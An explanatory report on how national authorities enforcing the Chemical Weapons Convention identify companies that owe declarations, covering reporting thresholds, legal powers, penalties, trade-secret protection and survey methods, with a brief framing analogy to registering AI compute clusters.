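# How national authorities identify companies that owe declarations under chemical weapons rules, and how a regulator could find unregistered AI compute clusters

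## What companies must declare and why some do not

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty from The Hague, counted 193 member states at the end of 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Because some chemicals used in weapons also have ordinary industrial uses, member states must send the OPCW regular reports, called declarations, on civilian plants and trade that could contribute to weapons production.

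Private companies hold most of the facts in those reports, so each member state has a national authority, a government office that collects the companies' data and deals with the OPCW. Some companies that owe a declaration never file one, and the national authority has to find them. A regulator that required operators of large AI compute clusters (groups of AI chips networked to work on one job) to register would have to run the same kind of search.

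A company reports to its own government, which then reports to the OPCW. In India, a plant files its forms for the past year by 31 January, according to the *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* from NACWC, the national authority. NACWC must pass the data to the OPCW by 31 March, which leaves two months to obtain missing information and correct errors. The United Kingdom's national authority, part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

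States miss their own deadlines too. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 76 states that filed on time for 2024 and 25 more that filed over the following year, including Kuwait, which filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. The remaining 92 members filed nothing for 2024, and the lack of a filing does not show whether a country has nothing to declare or has not checked.

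### Thresholds and exemptions

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, ordered by their danger and civilian use. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 is mostly precursors, the ingredients for such agents. Industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

A further category, discrete organic chemicals, is defined broadly instead of by a list, and covers almost any identifiable carbon compound outside a few exempt classes. Large producers must report even when their product is harmless because, as NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, someone could easily misuse such a plant to make weapons. A lower reporting threshold applies to organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine (PSF-chemicals), since some of them are inputs for chemicals on Schedules 1 and 2.

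A site must submit a declaration when it exceeds the amount shown below. The thresholds come from the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013*, as revised in 2022.

| Category | Activity that counts | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Production | Any amount for protective purposes (work on defences against toxic chemicals); 100 g a year in total for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Past year, and plans for the next |
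| Schedule 2 | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg of the one starred chemical in part A; 100 kg of any other part A chemical; 1 tonne of a part B chemical | Any of the past three years, or plans for the next |
| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes of one chemical | Past year, or plans for the next |
| Discrete organic chemicals | Production by synthesis | 200 tonnes of all such chemicals across the site, or 30 tonnes of one PSF-chemical in a plant | Past year |

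Production means forming a chemical through a reaction. Processing means treating a chemical physically, such as by formulating, purifying or diluting it, without converting it into another chemical. Repackaging does not count as processing. Consumption means converting a chemical into another one through a reaction. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical owes no site declaration.

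A scheduled chemical that exists only midway through a process counts toward a company's declaration if it is stable enough to isolate, even if nobody ever isolates it. The operator may never measure such a chemical, so the company can declare a calculated figure.

A company must declare discrete organic chemicals only if it synthesizes them. A pesticide firm that buys its active ingredients and blends them for sale does not have to declare them as discrete organic chemicals, though it may owe a Schedule 2 declaration if an ingredient is on that list. In a multi-step synthesis inside one plant, the company counts only the last organic product. If an intermediate goes to a second plant on the same site for conversion into another organic chemical, the company counts both chemicals.

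Mixtures have their own cut-offs. A company can ignore a mixture that contains 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 part B chemical. For Schedule 2 part A chemicals, the cut-off is 1 per cent, but a mixture with between 1 and 10 per cent is also exempt if the yearly amount stays below 10 kg of the starred chemical or 1 tonne of any other part A chemical. When a mixture counts, the company reports only the weight of the listed chemical in it, so it would report 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution as 7.8 tonnes.

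The Convention has no such cut-off for discrete organic chemicals, but the UK applies one of 5 per cent, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025). The same plant could therefore owe a declaration in one country and not in another.

The definition excludes carbon's oxides and sulfides, metal carbonates, compounds of only carbon and a metal, and polymers. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are also exempt. The UK guidance also excludes chemicals of biological origin, so ethanol from fermentation is exempt but ethanol synthesised from ethene is not.

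### A worked example

A company might make 120 tonnes of acetone, a solvent, in one plant and 40 tonnes of triphenylphosphine, a phosphorus compound, in another plant at the same site. The total of 160 tonnes is under the 200-tonne threshold, but the company must still declare the site because one plant made more than 30 tonnes of a single PSF-chemical. If the 40 tonnes had been split equally between two phosphorus compounds, the company would not have to declare the site.

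If the figures were instead 180 tonnes of acetone and 25 tonnes of triphenylphosphine, neither amount would cross a threshold alone. But PSF-chemicals are a kind of discrete organic chemical, so they count toward the site total, which would be 205 tonnes. The OPCW handbook says a common error is to treat PSF-chemicals as a separate class and leave them out of the sum. At this site, that error would give a total of 180 tonnes and no declaration.

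### Aggregate national data

States also report national totals, which the OPCW calls aggregate national data. For each Schedule 2 chemical, the state adds up what everyone in the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported during the year. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it adds up only production, imports and exports. It breaks the import and export figures down by partner country.

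The threshold weights are the same as for sites, but they apply to the country as a whole. If ten importers each bring in 4 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, none comes near the 30-tonne threshold, but the country has imported 40 tonnes and must report it. The authority can know this only if it has figures from most of the ten, including traders who own no plant. Member states have agreed how to report these totals, but each government decides how to collect the data.

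The UK collects Schedule 2 and 3 data with no minimum quantity, which adds to the authority's workload. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 253 organisations filed data for the national totals in 2025, while only 66 filed for discrete organic chemicals, nine for Schedule 2, one for Schedule 1 and none for Schedule 3. An authority that looked only for large plants would miss most of these organisations.

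The same figures do not show whether every company that owes a declaration files one. UK filers for discrete organic chemicals fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025, and filers for the national totals rose from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012. The department gives no reason for either change. The fall could reflect plant closures or companies that stopped filing, and the rise could reflect growth in trade or a better search for companies.

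### Why OPCW inspections cannot replace the national search

OPCW inspectors are badly placed to catch chemical plants that a national authority misses, because they choose their routine visits from the sites that states have declared. A summary of the verification regime on the website of UNIDIR (2026), a United Nations disarmament research institute, describes regular inspections of "declared military or industrial sites" to check the accuracy of declarations. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections: 11 at Schedule 1 facilities, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at producers of discrete organic chemicals. A member state can also request a challenge inspection of another member, including at undeclared places, but none did so that year.

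Many declared sites will not be inspected either, because the thresholds for inspection are higher than those for declaration. The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals, and 200 tonnes for Schedule 3. According to the NACWC guidelines, it is also 200 tonnes for discrete organic chemicals, and producers of these can expect no more than about one inspection in ten years. The site with 120 tonnes of acetone and 40 of triphenylphosphine must declare but falls below the inspection threshold, so if its owner never files, no routine inspection will reveal the omission.

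Inspections give some evidence that some companies do not declare. The OPCW handbook notes that states sometimes identify Schedule 2 and 3 sites only after several years of operation, and then declare only the latest year. Sometimes the missing years come to light only at the first inspection, after the state has already identified the site.

Inspectors also find the opposite error, where a site was declared but did not need to be. Typical cases are companies that blend chemicals without synthesising any, and companies that mistake sulfuric acid, which contains no carbon, for a PSF-chemical. Such mistakes have caused a large share of the unnecessary inspections of organic chemical plants. An authority therefore has to check the companies it finds before it declares them, or its search will lead to more unnecessary inspections.

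### Kinds of non-declarer

Companies fail to declare for different reasons, and the reason largely decides which search method will find them.

Some companies fail to declare because they do not know the rule. The OPCW counts lack of awareness among traders, industry and customs officers as one cause of mismatches between states' import and export figures. A small importer of an industrial chemical has little reason to read a disarmament treaty. Companies like this are probably the easiest to find, since they are not hiding and appear in business registers and trade-association lists. The authority can reach them by sending a survey to a wide candidate list, its working list of companies that might owe a declaration.

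Misclassification is harder for regulators to catch by writing to companies. Chemists generally regard sodium cyanide as inorganic, but under the Convention it is a discrete organic chemical. A polymer maker may think it is exempt and overlook the monomers (the polymer's building blocks) that it makes on site.

Schedule 2 is also difficult to apply because some of its entries cover whole families of chemicals. One covers chemicals with a phosphorus atom bonded to a single plain methyl, ethyl or propyl group, regardless of the rest of the molecule. The OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) indexes 2,236 scheduled chemicals, but a substance can belong to a schedule without appearing in the index. If a survey asks only whether a company makes declarable chemicals, a company that doesn't realize its product is covered will answer "no". If the survey asks for product names, registry numbers and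 tonnages, the authority's chemists can decide, and a site visit can settle doubtful cases.

Other companies cross a threshold without noticing, sometimes through ordinary growth and sometimes because of the hydrocarbon rule. A site that makes 5,000 tonnes of toluene and nothing else is exempt, but if it starts making one tonne of acetone as well, the whole site loses the exemption and all 5,001 tonnes count. Companies can also overlook the three-year period for Schedule 2. A site that consumed 1.2 tonnes of a part B chemical two years ago, and none since, still owes a declaration.

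A single survey will miss companies that cross a declaration threshold afterwards, so the authority has to check every year on those just below it. An authority that collects data without a minimum quantity, as the UK does, will already have many of their names. Authorities can also look for rising volumes in import records.

A company can also buy a scheduled chemical unknowingly, in a product sold under a trade name. Under the NACWC guidelines, a company that uses a formulation containing a Schedule 2 chemical must declare if it processes the formulation further, or converts the chemical into something else, in amounts above the threshold. Only the weight of the scheduled chemical counts towards the threshold. A buyer that reacts 4 tonnes of a product containing 35 per cent of a part B chemical has consumed 1.4 tonnes of the chemical and must declare, because the threshold is 1 tonne. If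 the product contained 30 per cent, the buyer would not have to declare, even though it would have consumed 1.2 tonnes, because mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a part B chemical are exempt.

A buyer that doesn't know a product's composition can answer a survey honestly and still be wrong. The supplier is more likely to know the composition, so its customer list is a better way to find such buyers. Customs data help when the shipment crossed a border and the customs entry identifies the chemical.

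The remaining companies conceal what they do. A questionnaire will not expose them and may alert them. The authority needs records that these companies do not control, such as customs entries, suppliers' sales records and other governments' export figures. It then needs to send inspectors with the power to examine the plant and books. Penalties matter most for these companies and for those that ignore the authority's letters.

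It is unclear how common concealment is. The common problems that the OPCW handbook describes are gaps in the law, ignorance, misreadings, late updates and clerical errors, none of which involves concealment. This is weak evidence that concealment is rare, because the handbook is a guide to filling in forms and a company that hid successfully would leave no case to describe. An authority can reasonably spend most of its effort on companies that fail to declare without meaning to hide anything, as long as it does not treat a full set of survey replies as proof that nobody is hiding.

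## Give the authority power to question companies

The Convention binds states, so in most countries a company has to answer the national authority's questions only if national law requires it. Article VII obliges each state to adopt the necessary measures but lets it choose the method. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) compared the methods states had chosen in the treaty's first years. Most had authorised an agency to collect information by whatever means it thought appropriate, and a few had set up permit systems.

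A law can give the authority four main tools: a general duty on companies to file, written notices to named companies, permits, and access to data that other agencies hold. Most of the laws below combine several of them.

### A general duty to file

A general duty requires every company that fits a description to identify itself without waiting for a letter. New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* (2012 reprint) places such a duty on anyone who produces, acquires, keeps, transfers or uses the chemicals that the Convention regulates. They must notify the minister as soon as practicable, keep records and send periodic reports.

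The UK asks for less at this stage. Section 23 of its *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* lets the minister order people of a given description to identify themselves, and the minister used that power to make *The Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996*. A company that exceeded a threshold last year must send its name, its address and the address of each plant site by 15 January. A company that plans to exceed a Schedule 2 or 3 threshold next year must give notice by 30 June. The authority then asks for the details in a written notice.

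As made in 1996, the regulations also reach some companies that owe no declaration. A large buyer of a 30 per cent Schedule 2 part B mixture owes no declaration but must still identify itself, because the regulations exempt only mixtures of 10 per cent or less. This lets the authority's chemists decide borderline cases. But a trader that imports less than the threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical does not have to identify itself, even though the UK counts such imports in its national totals, so the authority has to find those traders itself.

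India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* shows the problem with a very broad registration duty. Section 18 requires producers, users and traders to register, and forbids new businesses from starting until they have applied. The original wording set no minimum quantity, so it would have applied to anyone who used any amount of a Schedule 3 chemical. When the government brought the Act into force in July 2005, it left out section 18 and its penalty clause. A 2012 amendment allowed for exemptions and thresholds.

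A general duty to declare requires little of the authority, and companies that fail to declare can't use the excuse that nobody asked them. But it works only on companies that know about it.

### Written notices

Section 22 of the UK Act allows the minister to serve a notice on "any person" demanding information, if the minister has reasonable cause to believe it is needed for the Convention's work. Section 14 of New Zealand's Act and section 31 of Australia's are similar, and apply to anyone the responsible official thinks can give relevant information.

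A notice removes most of the doubt about what a company must submit. It comes with a form, a deadline and a warning that ignoring it is an offence. The authority can also use it to request facts, such as product names and tonnages, whereas under a general duty the company has to work out whether its chemicals are covered by the rules.

Section 22 of the UK Act lets the authority send notices to companies it does not suspect. The Act has a separate power, in section 21, for suspected offences. The authority could lawfully send a section 22 notice to every chemical company in a trade directory, provided it had reasonable cause to think it needed the answers. The usual objection, that notices reach only companies the authority already suspects, therefore overstates the legal limit.

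The objection is partly right in practice, because the authority needs a name and address for each notice and staff to check each reply. The UK's Schedule 2 form suits companies the authority already knows, because it arrives with the site, operator and plant details filled in, according to guidance from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. A company that has never filed gets no form unless it contacts the authority or the authority finds it some other way.

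Notices to known companies can, however, help the authority find others. The authority uses the same form to ask where the company got its Schedule 2 chemicals and who its customers are. The answers can reveal unwitting buyers of trade-name products. India's authority can also demand information by "general or special order", which appears to let it address a whole class of companies without naming each one. Like a general duty, such an order depends on companies hearing about it.

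A company that has missed several years of filings may be afraid to admit it. Section 28 of New Zealand's law makes an honest late answer less risky. It does not let anyone refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination, but it bars prosecutors from using an incriminating answer in criminal proceedings against the person who gave it, except on a charge of perjury.

### Permits

In a permit system, a company needs the government's permission before it operates. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (2016 text, Federal Register of Legislation) requires an operator to have a permit if a plant is likely to exceed the Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 threshold during the year. Most work with Schedule 1 chemicals also requires a permit. Permit holders must keep records and report on their plants, their chemicals and what they use the chemicals for.

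Tanzman and Kellman consider permits bureaucratically complex and sometimes onerous, but they argue that permits help the authority identify who must report. They also expect permits to make records more uniform and reports more punctual. They give no figures, but their reasoning is plausible. A permit application arrives before production starts, whereas a report on past activity can arrive more than a year later. Operating without a permit is also illegal in itself, which is harder to overlook than a missing form.

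Australia has since made its system less burdensome. The 1994 version of the Act required operators to renew their permits every year. By 2016, a new permit renewed automatically for four more years. Producers of discrete organic chemicals need no permit and only have to notify the government after a year in which they exceeded a threshold. In *Output 1.5*, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which runs the system, reported 34 facility permits in effect in June 2019.

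A company that has never heard of the Convention will not apply for a permit under it, so Australia has had to search for companies as well as require permits. According to the office's *Status of CWC implementation in Australia*, it has surveyed more than 3,000 companies and organisations since 1995 and found about 150 with relevant facilities, or roughly 5 per cent. Some of that work came before April 1997, when the Act took full effect, so the figures do not show how many companies ignored the permit rule.

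Japan and South Africa use variants. In Japan, as the law stood in 2000, a manufacturer with a permit had to keep a diary of the chemicals concerned and give it to the trade ministry by set dates. South Africa requires companies to register with a government council and then declare. Regulations under its *Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, 1993*, as amended in 2004, require declarations from anyone who must register, so a company cannot avoid declaring by staying off the register.

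The UK uses licences only for Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025 it issued individual licences to 11 organisations, two of which could produce such chemicals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. This seems sensible, because the most dangerous chemicals have few users and licensing them creates little paperwork. Trade permits can add information about companies that own no plant. New Zealand, for example, requires a permit to import or export scheduled chemicals, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Exporting and importing controlled chemicals*.

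### Data from other agencies

A company that has never heard of the Convention may still report its chemicals to a safety regulator, a customs office or an environmental agency. If the national authority can obtain those records, it can find the company without the company's help. Data access is therefore the best of the four tools for finding companies that do not know the rules.

Tanzman and Kellman describe two ways for a national authority to get the information it needs. A Finnish decree gave the national authority a right to obtain from other authorities the information it needed for supervision. Sweden relied on the reports companies already made under its law on hazardous chemical products, and needed only a minor change in that law's scope to cover Schedules 2 and 3.

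The Swedish method saves companies from reporting twice, but the authority could miss companies that the Convention covers, because a safety law may use different thresholds or exempt intermediates that never leave the plant. The Finnish method is more flexible because the authority can ask several agencies for records, but the authority has to know which records exist and match them to companies.

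A right to ask other agencies for information is also of little use if another law forbids them to answer. In 2000, for example, German law allowed authorities to use data only for the purpose for which they had received it. Section 12 of India's Act avoids this problem by letting the authority demand information despite anything in other laws, and section 10 lets it issue binding written directions to any "person, officer or authority".

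For an authority starting from nothing, the strongest combination is probably a duty on companies to identify themselves, the power to send notices to anyone, and a right to other agencies' data. Permits are worth adding for the most dangerous chemicals. If the government can pass only one new power quickly, it should start with data access, provided other agencies hold useful records.

### Penalties for not reporting

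Tanzman and Kellman argue that a reporting duty without a penalty is "merely hortatory" and that too few companies will probably comply. They add that a penalty helps only if the government is willing to spend resources enforcing it. Both points are predictions, since the paper compares statutes and has no data on compliance.

The table shows seven countries' penalties for failing to report. The entries for Canada, Germany and Switzerland come from Tanzman and Kellman and date from 2000. The others come from the statutes.

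| Country | When failure is punishable | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No reasonable excuse | A fine, with no stated limit in the higher courts |
| New Zealand (2012 text) | No reasonable excuse | One year in prison or NZ$100,000 |
| Australia (2016 text) | Intentional or reckless, with no reasonable excuse | One year in prison; two years for permit holders who fail to keep records or report |
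| India (with 2012 amendments) | Any failure | 100,000 rupees, plus up to the same amount per day if the failure continues after conviction; or three years in prison; or both |
| Switzerland (2000) | Deliberate or negligent | Deliberate: prison or 1 million francs. Negligent: six months or 100,000 francs |
| Germany (2000) | Negligence is enough | Administrative fine of 100,000 marks |
| Canada (2000) | Not specified in the paper | Five years in prison or C$500,000 for the more serious form of the offence |

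The middle column differs in places from Tanzman and Kellman, who list the UK, New Zealand and Australia as punishing only intentional or reckless failures. The UK and New Zealand provisions they cite do not mention intent or recklessness, and punish any failure without a reasonable excuse. Their description fit section 31 of Australia's Act in 1994, which punished people who "intentionally or recklessly" ignored a notice. The section no longer contained those words by 2016, but the Act now applies Australia's Criminal Code, whose default rules require intention or recklessness when an offence does not name a mental element. The Federal Register of Legislation lists a later version of the Act, from October 2024.

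The choice between intent and negligence matters because many companies that fail to declare have never heard of the duty. If the law punishes only deliberate failure, the authority can't punish these companies until it has told them about the duty. A written notice solves this, since a company that has received one can hardly plead ignorance. Punishing negligence pushes companies to check the rules themselves, but it also gives a company that discovers an old mistake a reason not to report it. The two Swiss tiers, whose fines differ tenfold, are a reasonable compromise.

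In Australia, a late permit application remains valid, and the Act's only specific sanction for lateness is that the director may name the applicant in the annual report. This leniency encourages companies to come forward but gives them little reason to apply on time.

Lawmakers also have to decide who is liable. A large company can treat a fine as a business cost, so the threat of personal punishment gives its directors more reason to read the authority's letter. In the UK, a director or manager is guilty along with the company if the offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect. India goes further and presumes that everyone who was in charge of the business is guilty, unless they prove that they did not know or that they took due care. Australia attributes an employee's conduct to the company unless the company shows that it took reasonable precautions. These defences give companies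 a reason to set up internal checks, which may uncover declarable chemicals before the authority does.

Prison terms show that the duty is serious, but prosecutors may hesitate to seek them over a missing form. Fines are easier to use, especially administrative ones that need no criminal trial. India's authority can also, without going to court, order a company to close or order a supplier to cut off the company's electricity or water.

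In the UK, a knowingly false answer to a notice can bring two years in prison, but ignoring the notice brings only a fine. A company with something to hide therefore risks less by not replying than by lying, so the authority should follow up unanswered notices first. New Zealand sets the same maximum penalty for both offences.

### Protecting trade secrets

Declarations can reveal production methods and customer lists that competitors would want. Tanzman and Kellman point out that small differences in a process can give a chemical company a significant advantage, and that some specialist firms depend on a few trade secrets. A firm that expects the government to leak its data has a reason to leave things out or not reply. The problem is worst for questions about suppliers and customers, because the answers are commercially sensitive and also the most useful for finding other companies.

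Most of these laws therefore punish officials who disclose what companies tell them. The maximum penalty is two years in prison in Australia, and one year in prison or a NZ$100,000 fine in New Zealand. In India the sentence ranges from one year to life, so an official who leaks a declaration faces a much heavier penalty than a company that never files one.

How officials handle companies' data also matters. The UK lets companies choose among four levels of confidentiality, from "not restricted" to "highly protected". Even at the lowest level, officials keep the data in secure areas and ask the company before releasing anything. Tanzman and Kellman also suggest letting companies object before any disclosure, and running trial submissions to test whether the forms expose secrets. They expect such measures to encourage reporting, but offer no evidence of how large the effect is.

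Secrecy rules that are too strict can also obstruct the search. An authority may need to show customs officers a list of known importers, or ask a safety regulator about a particular plant. The law should explicitly allow this. According to Tanzman and Kellman, the UK's secrecy clause permits disclosure for the purposes of the Convention, for criminal investigations and for enforcing import and export restrictions.

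## Build a list of possible declarers and survey them

A legal power to question companies is useful only if the authority knows which companies to question. Countries joining the Convention have little time to find out, because their first declarations are due within 30 days after it takes effect for them. The OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2002), a checklist for national authorities, lists identifying the affected companies among the tasks to finish before the Convention takes effect.

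The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019) advises authorities to contact companies that may be affected and to use all available data to identify declarable activities. The OPCW presents both as best practices, not obligations, and does not specify which data to use, so each authority has to design its own search. The authority gathers names, merges and screens them, sends a questionnaire, follows up with companies that do not reply, records a reason for each exclusion, and starts again the next year.

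### Gather names

No single list covers every possible declarer, partly because some are outside the chemical industry. In the Australian foreign ministry's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, Geoffrey Shaw, the official in charge of that work, reports that the country had about 60 declarable facilities in early 2001. Some belonged to makers of polyurethane foam and fabrics, who used Schedule 2 flame retardants. Shaw adds that the ink and dye industry widely uses thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 precursor of sulfur mustard. *U.S. Industry Has Obligations Under the Chemical Weapon Convention* (Smirnow, 1995) lists aerospace, cosmetics, electronics, mining, paper and pharmaceuticals as U.S. industries that often consume covered chemicals.

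The table shows which possible declarers each kind of list is likely to include and which it is likely to miss. The scope of these lists varies by country, so the authority should check what each one covers before relying on it.

| Source of names | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trade association members | Established chemical makers | Small firms that never joined; users in other industries |
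| Commercial directories | Firms that advertise chemicals, including traders | Plants that use all their output themselves; new firms |
| Business registers | Companies of any size registered under a chemical activity | Companies registered under another activity, such as textiles |
| Chemical inventories | Makers and importers of named substances | Intermediates and small quantities, if the inventory law exempts them |
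| Environmental and safety permits | Sites that store or emit hazardous chemicals, in any industry | Sites below the permit threshold; traders without a plant |
| Universities | Laboratories that make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals | Research laboratories in companies and hospitals |
| Suppliers | Buyers of scheduled chemicals, including products with trade names | Companies that make the chemical themselves or import it directly |

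Trade associations are the easiest place to start, because one circular reaches all their members. The OPCW also works with them, and invited national associations to meet the authorities in Doha in October 2025 (*Twelfth Annual Meeting of Representatives of the Chemical Industry and National Authorities*, 2025). But a chemical association mostly represents firms that already think of themselves as chemical companies, so the authority should also approach the associations for foam, textiles, inks, paper and cosmetics.

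Business registers are better for finding small firms, provided the authority selects enough activity codes. If it selects only "manufacture of chemicals", it will miss the foam makers. Permits and inventories avoid this problem because the authority can search them by substance.

Universities are easy to overlook because they don't sell the chemicals they make. Shaw writes that several Australian universities made small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals in general research, such as nitrogen mustard as an intermediate in making other compounds. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Annual Report 1998-99*, the office identified seven more facilities that needed permits that year, and six of them worked with Schedule 1 chemicals. Ten Schedule 1 facilities held permits in June 1999, so the six newly identified ones may have made up more than half of the total.

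Many such laboratories stay below the 100-gram threshold and owe no OPCW declaration, but national law may still require a permit. A university's safety office is a good contact because it can reach every department. Deakin University's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, for example, tells staff that the treaty covers research and development.

Suppliers can reach buyers who do not appear on any chemical list. The OPCW framework advises authorities to encourage chemical companies to tell customers about the Convention if those customers might owe declarations. But if a supplier only encloses a leaflet with its deliveries, the authority does not learn who received it. An authority with the power to demand customer names should also do that, and use leaflets to reach buyers further down the supply chain.

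### Merge the lists and screen the names

A company may appear under its parent's name on one list, a trade name on another and a site address on a third. Merging records by company name alone can also delete a real site when a company has two plants, and the company may owe a declaration for each. The safest approach is to keep one record per site and link each record to the owner's registration number.

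Chemical plants also change owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, oversees declarations by US industry. Its *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) reviews the first five years of these declarations and reports that mergers in the chemical industry required facilities to file changes of name and owner outside the usual reporting periods. A company that bought an undeclared plant might not know that it had anything to report.

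Each record should show every list on which the name appeared, even after merging, because the overlap between lists can later help the authority estimate how many companies are still missing.

Screening then removes companies that clearly owe nothing. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme for Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a handbook for companies, sets out three questions that an authority can use too:

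1. Does the company handle a scheduled or discrete organic chemical?
2. Does it produce, process, consume, import or export that chemical?
3. Do the quantity and concentration exceed the thresholds?

The authority can often guess the answers to the first two questions from a company's products and processes, but it rarely knows the tonnage. It should therefore leave the third question for the questionnaire and keep companies it is unsure about on the list.

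The screen has to cover what a company buys as well as what it sells. A foam maker, for example, may blend dimethyl methylphosphonate, a flame retardant in Schedule 2 part B, into its foam. Blending counts as processing, so the company owes a declaration if it processes more than 1 tonne of it a year. An official who looked only at the company's products would remove it from the list, because the foam is a polymer and therefore exempt.

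Software can identify scheduled chemicals by matching product names against a database, but it can't rule a product out. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office has a database of more than 29,000 scheduled chemicals, but it is incomplete, as is the OPCW's index. If a product has no match, a chemist has to look at its structure.

### Send a questionnaire

Most companies on a wide list will owe nothing, so a long form would waste their time and the authority's. A better method is to send everyone a one-page form that asks for the site's main products, whether it carries out chemical reactions, and which chemicals it buys in bulk. Companies that the authority cannot rule out from those answers get a second form, which should ask for:

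- each relevant chemical's name, registry number and tonnage
- what the site did with it, such as reacting, blending, repackaging or trading it
- the concentration of any mixture, or the supplier's name if the company does not know
- for Schedule 2 chemicals, figures for the past three years and plans for the next
- suppliers and customers for scheduled chemicals
- the person who completed the form, and a second contact.

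The compliance handbook suggests that companies first list every chemical on site, using sources such as chemical databases, warehouse receipts and stock records. The authority can include this advice with the form.

The form should ask for production figures, not sales figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that companies sometimes based declarations on accounting data such as sales, most often when staff away from the plant filled in the forms. The companies then had to correct their declarations.

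In a survey, the same mistake could cause the authority to miss a declarable site. If a plant makes 35 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, sells 25 tonnes and stores the rest, it must declare because production exceeds 30 tonnes. Working from invoices, head office would report 25 tonnes and conclude that the company does not have to declare. The authority should therefore write to the plant as well as to head office.

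Companies also need somewhere to send questions. Between 2000 and early 2006, the US bureau made 338 determinations to help companies find out whether the rules covered their chemicals. The UK government tries to prevent some of these questions by publishing guidance with examples of declarable and non-declarable chemicals and of processes that do not count as production.

### Chase companies that do not reply

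A company that does not reply may have closed or moved, may think the letter does not concern it, or may be hiding something. The authority should first check the address against the business register, then send a reminder to a named person and follow up by phone. If that fails, it can send a formal notice with a deadline and a penalty, and finally visit the company.

Among companies that have not replied, it makes sense to start with those whose products or permits suggest that they owe a declaration. But if the authority never pursues the others, it cannot know whether it was right to set them aside. One solution is to pursue a random sample of them until each company answers. If 600 companies remain and 3 in a sample of 60 turn out to owe declarations, about 30 of the 600 may owe them. An estimate from so few cases is rough, but it would justify pursuing the other 540.

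### Record why a company is not declarable

A finding of "not declarable" applies to one site in one year, and the next official needs to know the reason for it. The record should give the chemical, the activity, the quantity, the rule that exempts the site, the evidence and the date, not just the company's word that it has nothing to declare. This is a useful entry: "Produced 170 tonnes of discrete organic chemicals in 2025, none containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine; threshold 200 tonnes; production log seen."

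The reason also determines when the authority should ask again. It needs to recheck the site with 170 tonnes every year, but it can leave a warehouse that only repackages chemicals alone until the warehouse's business changes. If the authority decides that a product is covered, it should search earlier refusals for other companies that handle the same product.

### Repeat the search each year

The OPCW framework recommends periodically reviewing the activities that the Convention covers and keeping a record of key contacts at declarable facilities. Australia's office reported in 1999 that it had reminded each company and organisation of its obligations. Reminders help known declarers file on time, but to find new ones the authority has to obtain fresh copies of the source lists each year, compare them with the previous year's, and send the questionnaire to new names.

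A regulator can ask for less paperwork from companies that already declare. In 2004 the US bureau proposed a short form for producers of discrete organic chemicals whose activities had not changed, and expected it to reduce paperwork for a quarter of them. The forms in Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) include a "No Changes" certification. This saves time for the company and the regulator, but a company may tick the box out of habit after its production has changed. Asking for a full form every few years would limit that risk.

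The authority also has to remove closed sites from its list. Australia declared 63 facilities for 1998 and 39 for 2021. When a plant closes, the authority should ask who bought its equipment or took over its customers, because the new producer may not be on any list.

### What Australia's survey found

In its survey, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office has contacted more than 3,000 organisations since 1995 and found relevant facilities at around 150, or about one in twenty. The office published these undated figures alongside a table of declarable sites as of 30 June 2024, but the figures could be older. It does not explain how it chose the organisations, how many replied, or whether the total counts some organisations more than once.

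The 150 is a running total, so Australia may never have had 150 declarable organisations at once. The table for June 2024 shows 35 declarable facilities, of which 27 produced discrete organic chemicals.

Another country could use the one-in-twenty figure for a first estimate of its workload, but not to judge whether its own search was complete. The share depends on how broad the survey list is, and a high share can mean that the list was too narrow. An authority that writes only to large chemical makers, for example, may find that half of them owe declarations and still miss every foam maker.

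Australia's survey of importers shows how much work a wide search takes. The office had planned to get import figures from customs statistics, but these proved unreliable, so it surveyed companies every year instead. In 1998–99 it contacted more than 220 importers and found that fewer than 25 had imported Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals. The office called the process "administratively cumbersome and time consuming" for industry and itself, and said it was not guaranteed to find all imports.

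The office repeated the survey to collect data for 1999, with almost identical results. By then it had already secured a permit system for importers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, which took effect in January 2000. One permit could cover several shipments of the same chemical. According to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Output D CWC Implementation*, officials sent about 500 information packages to importers and personally contacted all the known importers of scheduled chemicals. They issued 28 permits for Schedule 2 and 3 imports in the year to June 2000.

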